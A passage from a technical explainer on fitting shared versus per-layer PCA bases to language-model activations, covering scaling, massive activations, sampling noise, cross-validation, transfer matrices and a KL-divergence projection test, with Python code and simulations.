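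Subtracting each segment's own mean removes the between-segment part, which is the right choice for testing whether tokens spread out in the same directions at every layer. Someone plotting the path through depth may prefer to keep the drift, but should then report how much of the explained variance comes from it. The decomposition holds for any grouping of the vectors, so token positions or kinds of prompt can produce the same effect as layers.

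### Scaling and rank

The within-segment part is a plain average of covariances, so a layer whose vectors are ten times as long counts a hundred times as much. Suppose the tokens at layer 5 vary only along $e_1$, with variance 1, and the tokens at layer 25 vary only along $e_2$, with variance 100. The best single direction for the two layers is $e_2$, which explains 99% of the pooled variance but none of the variance at layer 5.

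Residual streams tend towards this situation by default. If every layer adds an independent update of the same size, the variance grows in proportion to depth, so the last of 32 layers counts 32 times as much as the first in the fit.

Dividing each segment's centred vectors by their root-mean-square length gives every segment a total variance of 1. The pooled explained variance is then the mean of the segments' own explained variances. Only the fit needs this scaling. It doesn't change any vector's direction, so the resulting basis can also project the unscaled activations. Scaling every vector to length 1 is a stronger option, which also removes differences in length between tokens in the same layer. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is common in other uses of PCA but risky here, because separate factors for each layer would stretch the axes differently at each depth, and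 the layers would no longer share a coordinate system.

The function below centres and scales each segment, fits the basis and returns the share of variance that each segment keeps.

```python
import numpy as np

def pooled_basis(segments, k):   # list of (n, d) arrays
    X = [np.asarray(h, dtype=np.float64) for h in segments]
    X = [x - x.mean(0) for x in X]
    C = sum(x.T @ x / np.sum(x**2) for x in X) / len(X)
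    V = np.linalg.eigh(C)[1][:, ::-1][:, :k]
    kept = [np.sum((x @ V)**2) / np.sum(x**2) for x in X]
    return V, kept
```

The list `kept` is more informative than its mean, because the mean can be 80% even when one layer has lost nearly everything. One can also use the list to choose the rank, by raising $k$ until the lowest share in it is acceptable. With the usual alternative, a threshold on the pooled figure, high shares in some segments can make up for low shares in others.

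### How many new dimensions a rotation enters

Once means and sizes are accounted for, the loss from a global basis depends on how the directions change. In the simplest case, each layer's activations lie along one line, with the same variance at every layer.

Let the line sweep evenly through 90 degrees within a plane. At angle $\varphi$ it points along $u = (\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ and the covariance is $uu^\top$. Averaging over the sweep gives

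$$\bar C = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/\pi \\ 1/\pi & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with eigenvalues } \tfrac12 \pm \tfrac1\pi = 0.82 \text{ and } 0.18 .$$

The best fixed line is the diagonal, which keeps 82% of the variance on average, with all of it kept in the middle of the sweep and half at either end. For a sweep through $\Theta$ radians, the best fixed line keeps $\tfrac12(1 + \sin\Theta/\Theta)$ of the variance. This is 98% for 30 degrees and 50% for 180 degrees, where every fixed line does equally badly. A fixed plane keeps 100% throughout a sweep of any size.

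If the line instead points in a different direction at each of 32 layers, with all the directions mutually perpendicular, the average covariance has 32 equal eigenvalues. The best fixed line then keeps 1/32 of the variance, about 3%. Ten directions keep 31%, and keeping all the variance requires all 32.

One projection fits this line poorly because of how many new dimensions its turns enter, not because of how much it turns. The line turns by 90 degrees at every step, but a line that alternates between two perpendicular directions turns just as much and lies entirely in a plane.

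Small angles between neighbouring layers don't guarantee a small global basis either, because a residual stream can retain its existing directions and gain new ones at each layer. Suppose each of 32 layers adds the same amount of variance along one new direction. Each layer's subspace then contains the previous layer's, so the principal angles between neighbours are zero. Without rescaling, a global basis still needs 23 directions to keep 90% of the variance and 32 to keep all of it.

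If each segment has a subspace of rank $k$, a shared basis that loses nothing needs at least $k$ directions and at most $k$ times the number of segments, or $d$ if that is smaller. GPT-2 medium reaches the upper limit, since the leading directions that Sarfati and colleagues found at its different layers together span all 1,024 dimensions. These limits don't determine how much a smaller shared basis would lose. In the example of the accumulating stream, the last nine directions together hold less than 10% of the variance.

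### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest at a few token positions, often the first. Early feed-forward layers add these values, called massive activations, to the residual stream. Massive activations turn a token into an attention sink, which receives a great deal of attention largely regardless of its content.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on PCA at the middle layer of ten models, using Wikipedia text and subtracting the mean. The first component's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, with 93% in Pythia-160M (a small open research model) and 97% in GPT-2.

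One token per text is enough to do this, because variance grows with the square of distance. Suppose the first of 128 tokens forms one segment and the rest form another, and the first lies 40 times as far from the others' mean as they typically do. The difference between the two groups then contributes 12.4 units of variance and the ordinary tokens contribute about 1, so a single component holds roughly 93% of the total. In real models, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found the first token's vector to be up to 310 times the usual length in Llama-3.1-8B and 18 times in Pythia-160M, but 1.5 times in OLMo-2-7B.

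An explained-variance figure for an affected layer means little until the first component is out of it. If that component holds a share $w_1$ and a basis containing it explains a share $E$ of the total, then

$$\text{share explained of everything else} = \frac{E - w_1}{1 - w_1} .$$

In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, the first component accounts for 93.4% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.934$), so a basis that explains 95% of the total variance explains only 24% of the variance outside that component. Delisle and Tan show the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large set. The autoencoders they trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

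The first component's share of the variance also changes with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the last layer. A global basis can therefore seem to fit very well in the middle of the network and poorly at the end, even if ordinary tokens vary in the same directions throughout.

Rescaling each layer as a whole doesn't solve this. If layer 12 and the last layer of Pythia-1.4B are each scaled to a total variance of 1, the variance outside the first component is about 0.07 at layer 12 and 0.89 at the last layer. This remaining variance would give the last layer nearly 13 times as much influence on the shared basis as layer 12.

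Dropping the first position is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't always work. It lowered the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, presumably because massive activations also occur at other positions in that model. For a published set of Qwen autoencoders, Delisle and Tan instead dropped every token whose vector was longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At early and middle layers, all three cutoffs removed about 0.8% of the tokens, so the choice hardly mattered. Before these tokens were dropped, the unexplained share of variance was 92 to 220 times as large outside the first component as overall. Afterwards, the two shares were almost equal.

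Scaling every vector to length 1 has a similar effect, since no token can then lie far from the others. One can also remove the first component before fitting and store each token's coordinate along it separately. The model uses this component for its attention sinks, so anyone who runs the model on vectors reconstructed from the projection has to add it back.

### Three studies that pool the layers

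Three studies each fit one basis to all layers but prepare the activations differently: *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*; the work of Gahtan and colleagues; and Quemy's *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026).

| Study | Vectors in the fit | Centring | Scaling | Rank | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Functional Subspace* | every token of 200 prompts per task | one mean for all vectors | each vector to length 1, before centring | 30 | none for explained variance |
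| Gahtan and colleagues | one average per passage and layer | not stated for the shared basis | none stated | up to 64 | none stated |
| Quemy | one average per vocabulary token and layer | each layer's own mean | each layer by its radius | 16 | 20% of tokens, for the layer-to-layer predictions |

The first row is somewhat uncertain. *Functional Subspace* describes its data matrix as having one row per token, which could mean one matrix per layer. But it then follows the same numbered components from layer to layer, which makes sense only if the layers share a basis.

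If the basis is shared, the 40–90% of variance that its 30 components capture includes shifts of the mean between layers and between kinds of token, because one mean was used for all of them. The prompts all had five worked examples and a question in a fixed layout, so their activations probably needed fewer directions than those of ordinary text would. Scaling each vector to length 1 should at least have kept massive activations from inflating the figure.

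The paper's better evidence for a shared basis is that some components behave consistently across layers. It tested whether an answer word's coordinate along a component is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the question word and the separator between the two words. In 35 of 36 combinations of model and task, this sum explained at least 80% of the variance, averaged over the three best fits, compared with 1–2% when the answers were shuffled. In GPT-NeoX-20B, component 9 gave a good fit at layer after layer, although several other components have higher variance.

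These components also affected the output. In three of the four models tested, pushing the last separator along the three best-fitting components at five middle layers changed the answer in 96–100% of trials. An equally large push along the three worst-fitting components changed it in 1–25%. The exception was Gemma-3-27B, where the best-fitting components had a clear effect on two tasks but changed the answer in only 9% of trials on the third, compared with 6% for the worst-fitting.

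Gahtan and colleagues use a shared basis only as a side check on a measure called effective depth, which is 1 if all layers of a model are alike and equals the number of layers if they are unrelated. Effective depth was between 1.08 and 2.30 in sixteen models with 6 to 64 layers. The main version of the measure uses CKA, which ignores rotation, so a low effective depth doesn't show that the layers share a subspace.

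A high dissimilarity between layers also doesn't show that they need separate bases. The study compares its models with an idealised network whose layers add updates that have the same covariance and are uncorrelated with one another across inputs. The CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, is then $i/j$, so layers 1 and 32 look almost unrelated. But their covariances differ only by a scale factor, so one basis fits both equally well.

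The shared-basis version multiplies each passage's projected coordinates at one layer by its coordinates at another. Unlike CKA, this similarity would fall if a layer moved its content into new directions. Gahtan and colleagues report that it agrees qualitatively with the CKA version, but they don't give its values or say how much variance the basis retains. The formula doesn't centre the projected vectors, so a mean vector common to all layers would raise the similarity by itself.

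The CKA results also depend on vector length. Scaling every token's vector to length 1 before averaging over the passage lowered the effective depth of Gemma-3-12B from 2.30 to about 1.3.

Quemy provides the most detailed test of how a shared basis affects a trajectory. For each token in Pythia-160M's vocabulary, Quemy averages the activations at every position where that token comes next in 25,000 Wikipedia articles. This yields 25,268 paths of 13 points each, from input to output. The 16 shared directions keep 82.7% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance at the input, 79% in the middle of the network and 52% at the output.

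These figures are hard to reconcile. If every layer had equal weight, 82.7% would be the mean of the thirteen layers' shares, and the ten unreported shares would have to average 93%, which seems unlikely when the mid-network share is 79%. Perhaps some layers still had more variance than others after dividing by the "radius". Massive activations may also have raised the mid-network share, since Quemy doesn't mention excluding the first position. The vector at that position is included in the average for whichever token comes second in the article. If that token occurs only five times, the minimum in the study, this one vector could outweigh the other four.

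The axes are the same at every layer, but each of the twelve steps between layers has its own law of motion. Quemy fitted these laws on 80% of the tokens and tested them on the rest. A quadratic map predicted all twelve steps better than an affine one (a matrix plus an offset), with a median explained variance of 83% compared with 69%. Taken at face value, this means the layers bend the paths.

Most of the bend came from the projection. Quemy built an artificial flow in which every layer was affine in all 768 dimensions and projected it onto the same 16 directions. The quadratic map won all twelve transitions again, with 88% of its original margin. To see why, split each activation into the kept coordinates $z$ and the discarded coordinates $w$. An affine layer gives

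$$z_{\text{next}} = Az + Bw + b ,$$

and a law written in $z$ alone has to replace $w$ with its expected value given $z$. For a Gaussian cloud of points that expected value is linear in $z$, so the law still looks affine. For a bent cloud it is curved, and the law looks curved too. When Quemy replaced the real cloud with a Gaussian one of the same mean and covariance, the quadratic map won none of the twelve. In the full 768 dimensions, the non-affine part of a step was about 3% for the averaged paths and 17% for individual activations.

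The projection can also add apparent rotation. Quemy measured how much of the predictable movement circulates, meaning that it could not come from paths running downhill on any landscape. In the real flow, the share was 4–45%, depending on the layer. An artificial flow with symmetric maps cannot circulate in the full space, but 1–23% of its predictable movement still appeared to circulate after projection.

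The fitted laws also fail to reproduce whole trajectories. When Quemy started held-out tokens at their real input positions and applied the twelve laws in turn, with random noise at each step, the simulated tokens bunched together, with 0.53 times the real spread halfway through the network. Giving each simulated token the sequence of prediction errors from one real token, instead of fresh noise at every layer, brought the spread to between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real spread at every layer before the final normalisation. Part of what the laws treat as noise is therefore information that stays with a token from layer to layer, and some of it may lie in the 752 dimensions that the shared basis discards.

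## Overfitting and fair comparison when each segment has its own basis

Quemy's shared basis kept only 12% of the variance at the input of Pythia-160M. A basis fitted to that layer alone would have kept more of the variance in the data used to fit it, even if the layer had no directions of its own, because PCA also fits random variation in the sample. A fair comparison measures how much of that advantage remains on new text.

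### Why the training data always favour separate bases

Let $C_s$ be the covariance of the training vectors in segment $s$, $V_s$ the segment's own $k$ leading directions, and $V$ the global basis of the same rank. PCA picks $V_s$ to maximise the captured variance, so

$$\operatorname{tr}(V_s^\top C_s V_s) \;\ge\; \operatorname{tr}(V^\top C_s V) \qquad \text{for every segment } s .$$

Adding this up over the segments shows that separate bases never capture less of the training data than a global basis of equal rank, however the segments were chosen. Even if the tokens of a single layer are split randomly into 32 groups, 32 separate bases will still capture more than the global one.

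Overfitting can give separate bases a large advantage on their training data. Suppose each of 32 segments has 512 tokens, and the tokens vary equally in all 4,096 directions, so no subspace is better than another of the same size. Any 40 directions then hold about 1% (40/4,096) of the variance in new data. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the sample eigenvalues of pure noise, separate 40-direction bases explain about 13% of the variance in their training data, and a global basis of the same size explains about 2%.

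A basis fitted to a segment with few enough tokens fits it perfectly. For example, the activations of 41 tokens sum to zero after their mean is subtracted, so they span at most 40 dimensions. A rank-40 basis fitted to them therefore explains 100% of their variance, whatever the tokens are.

One can also count parameters. Specifying a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space takes $k(d-k)$ numbers, because each of its $k$ basis directions can tilt towards any of the $d-k$ directions outside it, while rotating the basis within the subspace leaves the subspace unchanged. For $k=40$ and $d=4096$, that is 162,240 parameters, so separate subspaces for 32 layers take 5.19 million. No single subspace takes that many, because $k(d-k)$ peaks at 4.19 million when $k=2048$.

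But the count alone is a poor guide to overfitting. A segment of 512 tokens supplies 2.1 million numbers, about 13 for each parameter of its subspace, yet in the pure-noise example its explained variance was still 13 times too high.

### How far sampling noise turns a subspace

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance a segment would have with unlimited text and $\hat\Sigma$ the covariance of the sample. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the angles between their leading subspaces. The original theorem requires a gap between eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ and eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, replace this with a gap in $\Sigma$ alone. Dividing their bound by $\sqrt k$ gives

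$$\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sin^2\theta_i}\;\le\;\frac{2\,\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert}{\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1}} ,$$

where $\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert$ is the largest error in the variance along any direction, and the denominator is the drop in true variance at the rank cutoff. The square of the left-hand side is 1 minus the overlap between the true and the estimated subspace.

The bound is informative only when that drop is large. Suppose the variances fall off as $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on. The drop between the fortieth and the forty-first is then 1/1,640. For Gaussian data, the error in the first variance alone is about $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the bound can't exclude perpendicular subspaces without more than 20 million independent tokens. Real errors are usually smaller than the bound. Yu and colleagues construct a case with perpendicular subspaces to show that nobody can improve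 the bound's constant in general, but such cases are extreme. When the drop is small, errors near the rank cutoff only slightly reduce the variance that the projection captures.

For a single strong direction there is a formula for the typical error. Let the tokens vary with variance 1 in every direction and with an extra variance $t$ along one of them. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derives the squared cosine between the true direction and the first principal component of $n$ tokens. In the notation used here it is

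$$\cos^2\theta=\frac{1-g/t^2}{1+g/t},\qquad g=\frac dn ,$$

when $t^2$ exceeds $g$. Below that threshold the component has no relation to the true direction.

With $t=10$, $d=4096$ and $n=512$, we have $g=8$ and a squared cosine of $0.92/1.8=0.51$, so the estimate is 44 degrees from the true direction. Two windows of 512 tokens with the same true direction give estimates whose errors are independent and, in so many dimensions, almost perpendicular. The cosine between the two estimates is therefore the product of their cosines with the true direction, which is again 0.51. The windows appear to differ by 59 degrees even though their true direction is the same.

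| Tokens per window | Angle between estimate and truth | Apparent angle between two identical windows |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 66° | 81° |
| 512 | 44° | 59° |
| 2,048 | 25° | 35° |
| 8,192 | 13° | 19° |
| 32,768 | 7° | 9° |

The variances are misleading too. At 512 tokens, the formulas give the first component a variance of 19.8 in the training data, but the true direction has a variance of 11, and new tokens projected onto the estimated direction have a variance of only 6.1. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, explain that this happens because, with so many dimensions to search, some direction of pure noise will look better than the real one. They prove that the estimate converges on the true direction only if $d/n$ goes to zero, so collecting more tokens doesn't help if the dimension grows in proportion.

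The formula assumes independent tokens, Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, one signal direction, and large $d$ and $n$. "Noise" here means the tokens' variation in all other directions, since measurement error in activations is negligible. At finite sizes, Nadler finds no sharp threshold, but the estimate can suddenly move away from the signal direction when the sample varies more along a noise direction. *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, 2013) gives the same formula for several signals of different strengths, for $d$ up to $n$.

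Residual streams most obviously violate the equal-noise assumption. Their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, so the effective $d$ is probably well below 4,096, and strong directions should be easier to estimate than the table suggests. Heavy tails have the opposite effect. *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) reports that the largest sample eigenvalue was 17% too high for Gaussian data and 49% too high for a heavier-tailed distribution, in simulations with no signal and only one dimension per hundred samples.

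Correlated tokens also make the problem worse, because a window of 512 tokens contains less than 512 tokens' worth of information. If the correlation between tokens $h$ positions apart is $\rho^h$, the effective sample size for a variance is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2} .$$

With $\rho=0.9$, 512 tokens count as about 54 independent samples. The one-direction formula then gives an error of 80 degrees, but this is only a rough guide because the formula assumes independence. For a direction that separates one topic from another, the effective sample size is closer to the number of documents, so a segment drawn from five documents has five samples of topic, however long the documents are.

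### Split-half angles

The simplest check is to split a segment's documents randomly into halves, fit a rank-$k$ subspace to each half, and compute the principal angles between the two subspaces. Because both halves come from the same segment, the fits differ only through noise. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for single directions, each the difference between two groups' mean activations. It estimates each direction separately in two halves of the training patients and uses the cosine between the two estimates, instead of 1, as the ceiling for comparing different directions.

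Each half has fewer tokens than the whole segment, so its fit is noisier. In the example with 512 tokens per window, halves of 256 give a split-half angle of 71 degrees, well above the 59 degrees between two full windows. To compare like with like, fit half of segment $i$ and half of segment $j$ as well. For single directions one can then correct for the noise:

$$\cos\theta_{\text{true}}\approx\frac{\cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\cos\theta_{ii}\,\cos\theta_{jj}}} ,$$

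where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between halves of different segments and $\theta_{ii}$ and $\theta_{jj}$ are the split-half angles. With many directions of unequal strength the correction is only approximate, and it becomes useless when the split-half cosines are close to zero. It helps to average the cosines over many random splits before dividing.

The residual stream carries most of each vector from one layer to the next, so subspaces fitted to layers 5 and 6 on the same tokens share most of their sampling error. They may then agree better than two subspaces fitted to separate halves of the layer 5 data, which makes a real rotation between the layers look like noise. Fitting layer 5 on one half of the documents and layer 6 on the other half avoids this.

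The angle between subspaces from two datasets can be hard to interpret without knowing the angle between subspaces estimated from two halves of the same dataset. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) compares the leading 128-dimensional subspaces of two covariance matrices, one estimated from 1,000 Wikipedia prefixes and the other from 300 code prefixes. The mean principal angle is 56.4 degrees, which the paper takes as evidence that the subspace depends on the data. That may be right, but 300 prefixes are few for estimating 128 directions, and subspaces estimated from two halves of the code prefixes might differ nearly as much.

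The split-half figure is best reported with the chance overlap, which marks the other end of the scale. Delisle and Tan report the chance overlap for subspaces learned by autoencoders from different random seeds. In GPT-2 the learned subspaces have an overlap of 0.68, but random subspaces of the same ranks would reach 0.59. In Pythia-6.9B the overlap is lower, at 0.27, but much further above the chance level of 0.03.

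### The bootstrap

The bootstrap gives misleading results when there are fewer tokens than dimensions. It is a common way to measure how much a subspace moves between samples, by resampling the tokens with replacement and refitting a thousand times. In a bootstrap sample of 512 tokens, about ten tokens appear four or more times. In the one-direction example, each token has a squared length of about 4,096, so a token that appears four times contributes $4\times4096/512=32$ units of variance along its own direction. The leading direction of the original sample had only 19.8, so the leading components of the bootstrap sample point mostly at repeated tokens.

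El Karoui and Purdom studied the milder case in which $d$ is at most half of $n$. When the data were Gaussian and had no signal, the bootstrap overestimated the variance of the largest eigenvalue fourfold at $d/n=0.1$ and up to sixtyfold at $d/n=0.5$. Its estimates of the bias were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It worked well only when the largest eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. These results concern eigenvalues, but repeated tokens disturb the directions for the same reason.

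The bootstrap suits segments with many more tokens than dimensions, or with a few dominant components. Even then, it should resample whole documents, because resampling single tokens treats neighbouring tokens as independent. Repeated split-half fits avoid duplicates because they draw without replacement.

### Shuffled segment labels

One can test whether two segments differ at all by mixing their trials. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* computes the overlap between the subspaces for two sounds, then recomputes it many times with the sound labels shuffled across trials. The significance level is the fraction of shuffles that give a lower overlap than the real labels.

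For prompts, shuffling the labels of whole documents gives a baseline for the overlap. For two layers, the baseline comes from picking half of the documents at random and exchanging their vectors between the layers. Both baselines require subtracting each segment's mean and equalising the scale first. Otherwise the difference between the means becomes a leading direction of every shuffled segment, which raises the shuffled overlap and makes the real overlap look low even when only the means differ.

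*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) uses a different baseline of 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces drawn from the pooled covariance, as Elsayed and colleagues did for the motor cortex. Two segments could differ no more than these random subspaces do and still differ far more than sampling noise would explain, so shuffled labels are the better baseline for deciding whether segments share a subspace.

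Neither test measures whether a difference matters. With enough text, a one-degree rotation will be statistically significant, even though a global basis would lose almost nothing by ignoring it.

### Holding out whole documents

The explained variance lost by using a global basis instead of separate ones must be measured on documents not used for fitting. One way is to divide the documents into, say, five groups, fit the means, scales and bases on four, compute the explained variance on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been held out once. If the rank is also chosen from the data, it must be chosen using only the four training groups. Separate bases are guaranteed to explain at least as much variance as a global basis only on the documents used to fit them, so they can explain less on held-out documents.

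Holding out random tokens isn't enough. If token 101 of an article is in the training set and token 102 is in the test set, a basis can score well by fitting the article's topic. Documents that are near-copies, such as those sharing a prompt template, cause the same leak. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which fits subspaces for languages to activations on mathematics problems, splits 7,500 problems into two equal parts and keeps all translations of a problem in the same half. It also fits subspaces on all 7,500 problems and tests them on 250 problems from another collection. It warns that the two results differ in sample size as well as in collection, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of changing the text.

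In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) found that a more flexible model did worse on held-out data. They recorded the final-layer vector at the end of each sentence while models reasoned step by step, and predicted each vector from the one before. Their model projects every vector onto the same 40-dimensional subspace, which holds about half the variance, and switches between four linear rules for movement within it. On held-out data, it explained 74% of the variance of the next state, compared with 58% with a single rule and 60% with four rules but no projection. They attribute the 60% result to overfitting.

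The shared projection seems to have helped, but the scores are a little uncertain. The paper elsewhere gives a held-out figure of 68% for the full model, and the unprojected model may have had the harder task of predicting all dimensions.

### The transfer matrix

Cross-validation compares a segment's own basis with the global one. Fitting on segment $i$ and testing on segment $j$, for every pair, shows in addition which segments could share. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

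$$T_{ij}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\!\left(V_i^\top C_j^{\text{test}}V_i\right)}{\operatorname{tr}\!\left(C_j^{\text{test}}\right)} ,$$

the share of segment $j$'s held-out variance that segment $i$'s basis keeps. The function below computes the matrix and adds a last row for the global basis, using the function `pooled_basis` from the section on global projections.

```python
def transfer(train, test, k):   # lists of (n, d) arrays, split by document
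    mu = [x.mean(0) for x in train]
    V = [np.linalg.svd(x - m, full_matrices=False)[2][:k].T
         for x, m in zip(train, mu)]
    V.append(pooled_basis(train, k)[0])
    Y = [y - m for y, m in zip(test, mu)]
    return np.array([[np.sum((y @ v)**2) / np.sum(y**2) for y in Y]
                     for v in V])
```

The matrix is best read down its columns, because some segments are harder to compress than others under any basis. If a column's value in the last row equals or exceeds its value on the diagonal, that segment gains nothing from its own basis. Blocks of high values mean a few bases would serve all segments, while a band of high values along the diagonal means the subspace drifts gradually. A row that is low everywhere, including on the diagonal, usually belongs to a segment with too few tokens.

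In Carson and Reisizadeh's table of transfers, a model for Llama-2-70B trained on one reasoning task explained 73% of the variance on that task and 65% on another. Without a model trained on the second task, one can't tell whether the eight-point drop comes from a mismatch or from the second task being less predictable.

Dividing each column by its diagonal entry gives a cross-validated form of the variance-weighted overlap. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* uses such a ratio to compare the waking and sleeping brain and notes that it can exceed 1. The ratio exceeds 1 when another segment's basis, perhaps because it was fitted to more data, captures more variance in the held-out vectors than the segment's own basis does.

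The version without cross-validation is biased downwards. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* points out that even two identical conditions score slightly below 1, because each condition's components fit its own noise. The bias is usually small in motor cortex recordings, but it can be large for activations. In the 512-token example, a window's own basis appears to capture 19.8 units of variance and another window's basis captures 6.1, so two windows with the same true direction score 0.31.

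The global basis has an advantage in these comparisons because it is fitted to the vectors of all segments. That advantage should count when choosing a projection. To test whether the subspaces themselves differ, one can remove it by fitting the global basis to a random subset of vectors the size of one segment. When the segments are layers, the advantage is smaller than it looks, because the 16,384 vectors from 32 layers all come from the same 512 tokens.

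### Equal rank or equal parameter count

All of this compares bases of equal rank. It might seem fairer to give the global basis as many parameters as the separate ones have together, but on training data that settles the matter in advance. Take 32 subspaces of rank 40. A single subspace of rank 1,280 can contain them all, so it captures at least as much variance in every segment, and it has only 3.60 million parameters against their 5.19 million. The same holds for any number of segments, because

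$$Sk\,(d-Sk)\;<\;S\,k\,(d-k)$$

whenever there is more than one segment and the combined rank $Sk$ is no larger than $d$. The large subspace wins because it describes each token with 1,280 numbers where the separate bases use 40.

Equal rank is therefore the right comparison for plotting or for describing each point briefly. For compressing stored activations, the comparison should count both the bases and the coefficients of each vector. Storing 32 bases takes $32\times40\times4096$, or 5.24 million, numbers, plus 40 for each vector. A global basis of rank $K$ takes $4096K$ numbers, plus $K$ for each vector. With 16,384 vectors, the same total storage allows a global rank of 288. With a million vectors, it allows a rank of only 45, because the bases are then a small share of the total. One can then compare the two options on held-out text at equal storage.

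AIC and BIC, the usual formulas for penalising parameters, don't replace held-out text. They add 2 and $\ln n$ per parameter, respectively, to $-2$ times the log-likelihood, so they need a probability model. The usual one for PCA is a Gaussian with equal variance in all the discarded directions. When this model is fitted to the 41 tokens at rank 40, the discarded variance is zero and the likelihood is unbounded. The separate basis then scores better on both criteria, however large the penalty.

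Even in less extreme cases, both criteria rely on approximations that assume the sample is large relative to the model. Treating each correlated token as new evidence inflates the log-likelihood, which favours extra bases. It is also unclear what $n$ should be in BIC. With 16,384 tokens from 32 documents, the penalty per parameter is 9.7 if $n$ is the number of tokens but 3.5 if it is the number of documents.

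AIC and BIC make more sense after projection, when the model is small. Carson and Reisizadeh used them to choose four regimes for a mixture of Gaussians in 40 dimensions. With unrestricted covariances, four components have about 3,400 parameters, and the data contained about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions. But those transitions came from about 9,800 chains of reasoning, so they were not independent.

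### The projection test

Held-out variance still treats every unit of variance alike, and the earlier experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that a small share of it can carry an answer. To find out what a projection costs the model, replace each activation with its projection and let the model continue from there:

$$\hat h=\mu_s+VV^\top(h-\mu_s) .$$

Then compare the model's next-token probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ it gives after the replacement, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

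$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{w}p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)} ,$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if nothing has changed. Run the test on held-out documents, once with each segment's own basis and once with the global basis. Use the segment's own mean $\mu_s$ both times, so that the comparison concerns the directions alone. Tokens that act as attention sinks should keep their original vectors.

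A reconstruction can explain less variance and still better preserve the model's ability to predict text. *ReSAE* (2026) compares two kinds of sparse autoencoder in Pythia-1.4B. One reconstructs each layer's activations directly, while the other first removes whatever a linear map can predict from an earlier layer and learns only the remainder. The second kind explained less variance, but the model predicted text better with its reconstructions than with the first kind's when they replaced the activations at several layers at once.

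The replacement should be tested the way it will be used. Replacing one layer at a time shows where a basis fails, but it misses the errors that build up when all layers are replaced together and later layers receive vectors that earlier projections have changed.

A low divergence may only mean that the projection changed the activations little. *DecodeShare* (2026) discusses the reverse problem: removing a subspace that holds more of the activations' squared length tends to do more damage than removing another of the same rank, because it removes more. It is therefore useful to compare the projection with random noise of the same size as the discarded part. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* measured median divergences of 0.004, 0.10 and 0.54 for noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per coordinate. If a projection at that layer discards about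 0.5 per coordinate and the divergence is 0.3, the discarded part matters more than an equal amount of noise. If the divergence is 0.02, the model can largely do without the discarded directions.

In the same measurements, the divergence levels off for large disturbances. Two projections that both ruin the output may therefore get similar scores, so the test distinguishes projections best at ranks where the model still works. Reporting the median as well as the mean helps, because a few tokens with very large divergences can dominate the mean. The two bases are best compared by taking the difference in their divergences on each document and computing its standard error across documents.

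### A worked decision on simulated data

Simulated activations can test whether a procedure finds the right answer, because the answer is known in advance. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) checks its overlap measure this way, running simulated representations through the same analysis it uses for language models. In 768 or more dimensions, the false positive rate was near the intended 5%. When the simulation placed a known fraction of one direction inside the other subspace, the analysis detected the overlap in 89% of runs in 2,048 dimensions.

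The following example, also simulated, compares fitting a separate direction to each of two segments with fitting one global direction to both. Each segment has 4,096 dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in every direction and an extra variance of 10 along one direction. These high-variance directions are either identical or 30 degrees apart. The script simulates one of the four cases in the table and prints the held-out variances, with one row for each segment's basis and a last row for the global basis.

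```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
d, n, t, angle = 4096, 512, 10.0, np.radians(30)
u = np.zeros((2, d))
u[0, 0] = 1
u[1, :2] = np.cos(angle), np.sin(angle)

def draw(s):
    signal = np.sqrt(t) * rng.standard_normal((n, 1)) * u[s]
    return signal + rng.standard_normal((n, d))

def lead(x):
    return np.linalg.svd(x, full_matrices=False)[2][0]

train, test = [draw(0), draw(1)], [draw(0), draw(1)]
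V = [lead(train[0]), lead(train[1]), lead(np.vstack(train))]
print(np.array([[np.mean((y @ v)**2) for y in test] for v in V]))
```

The table gives the captured variance that the one-direction formula predicts. Any single run will scatter around these values.

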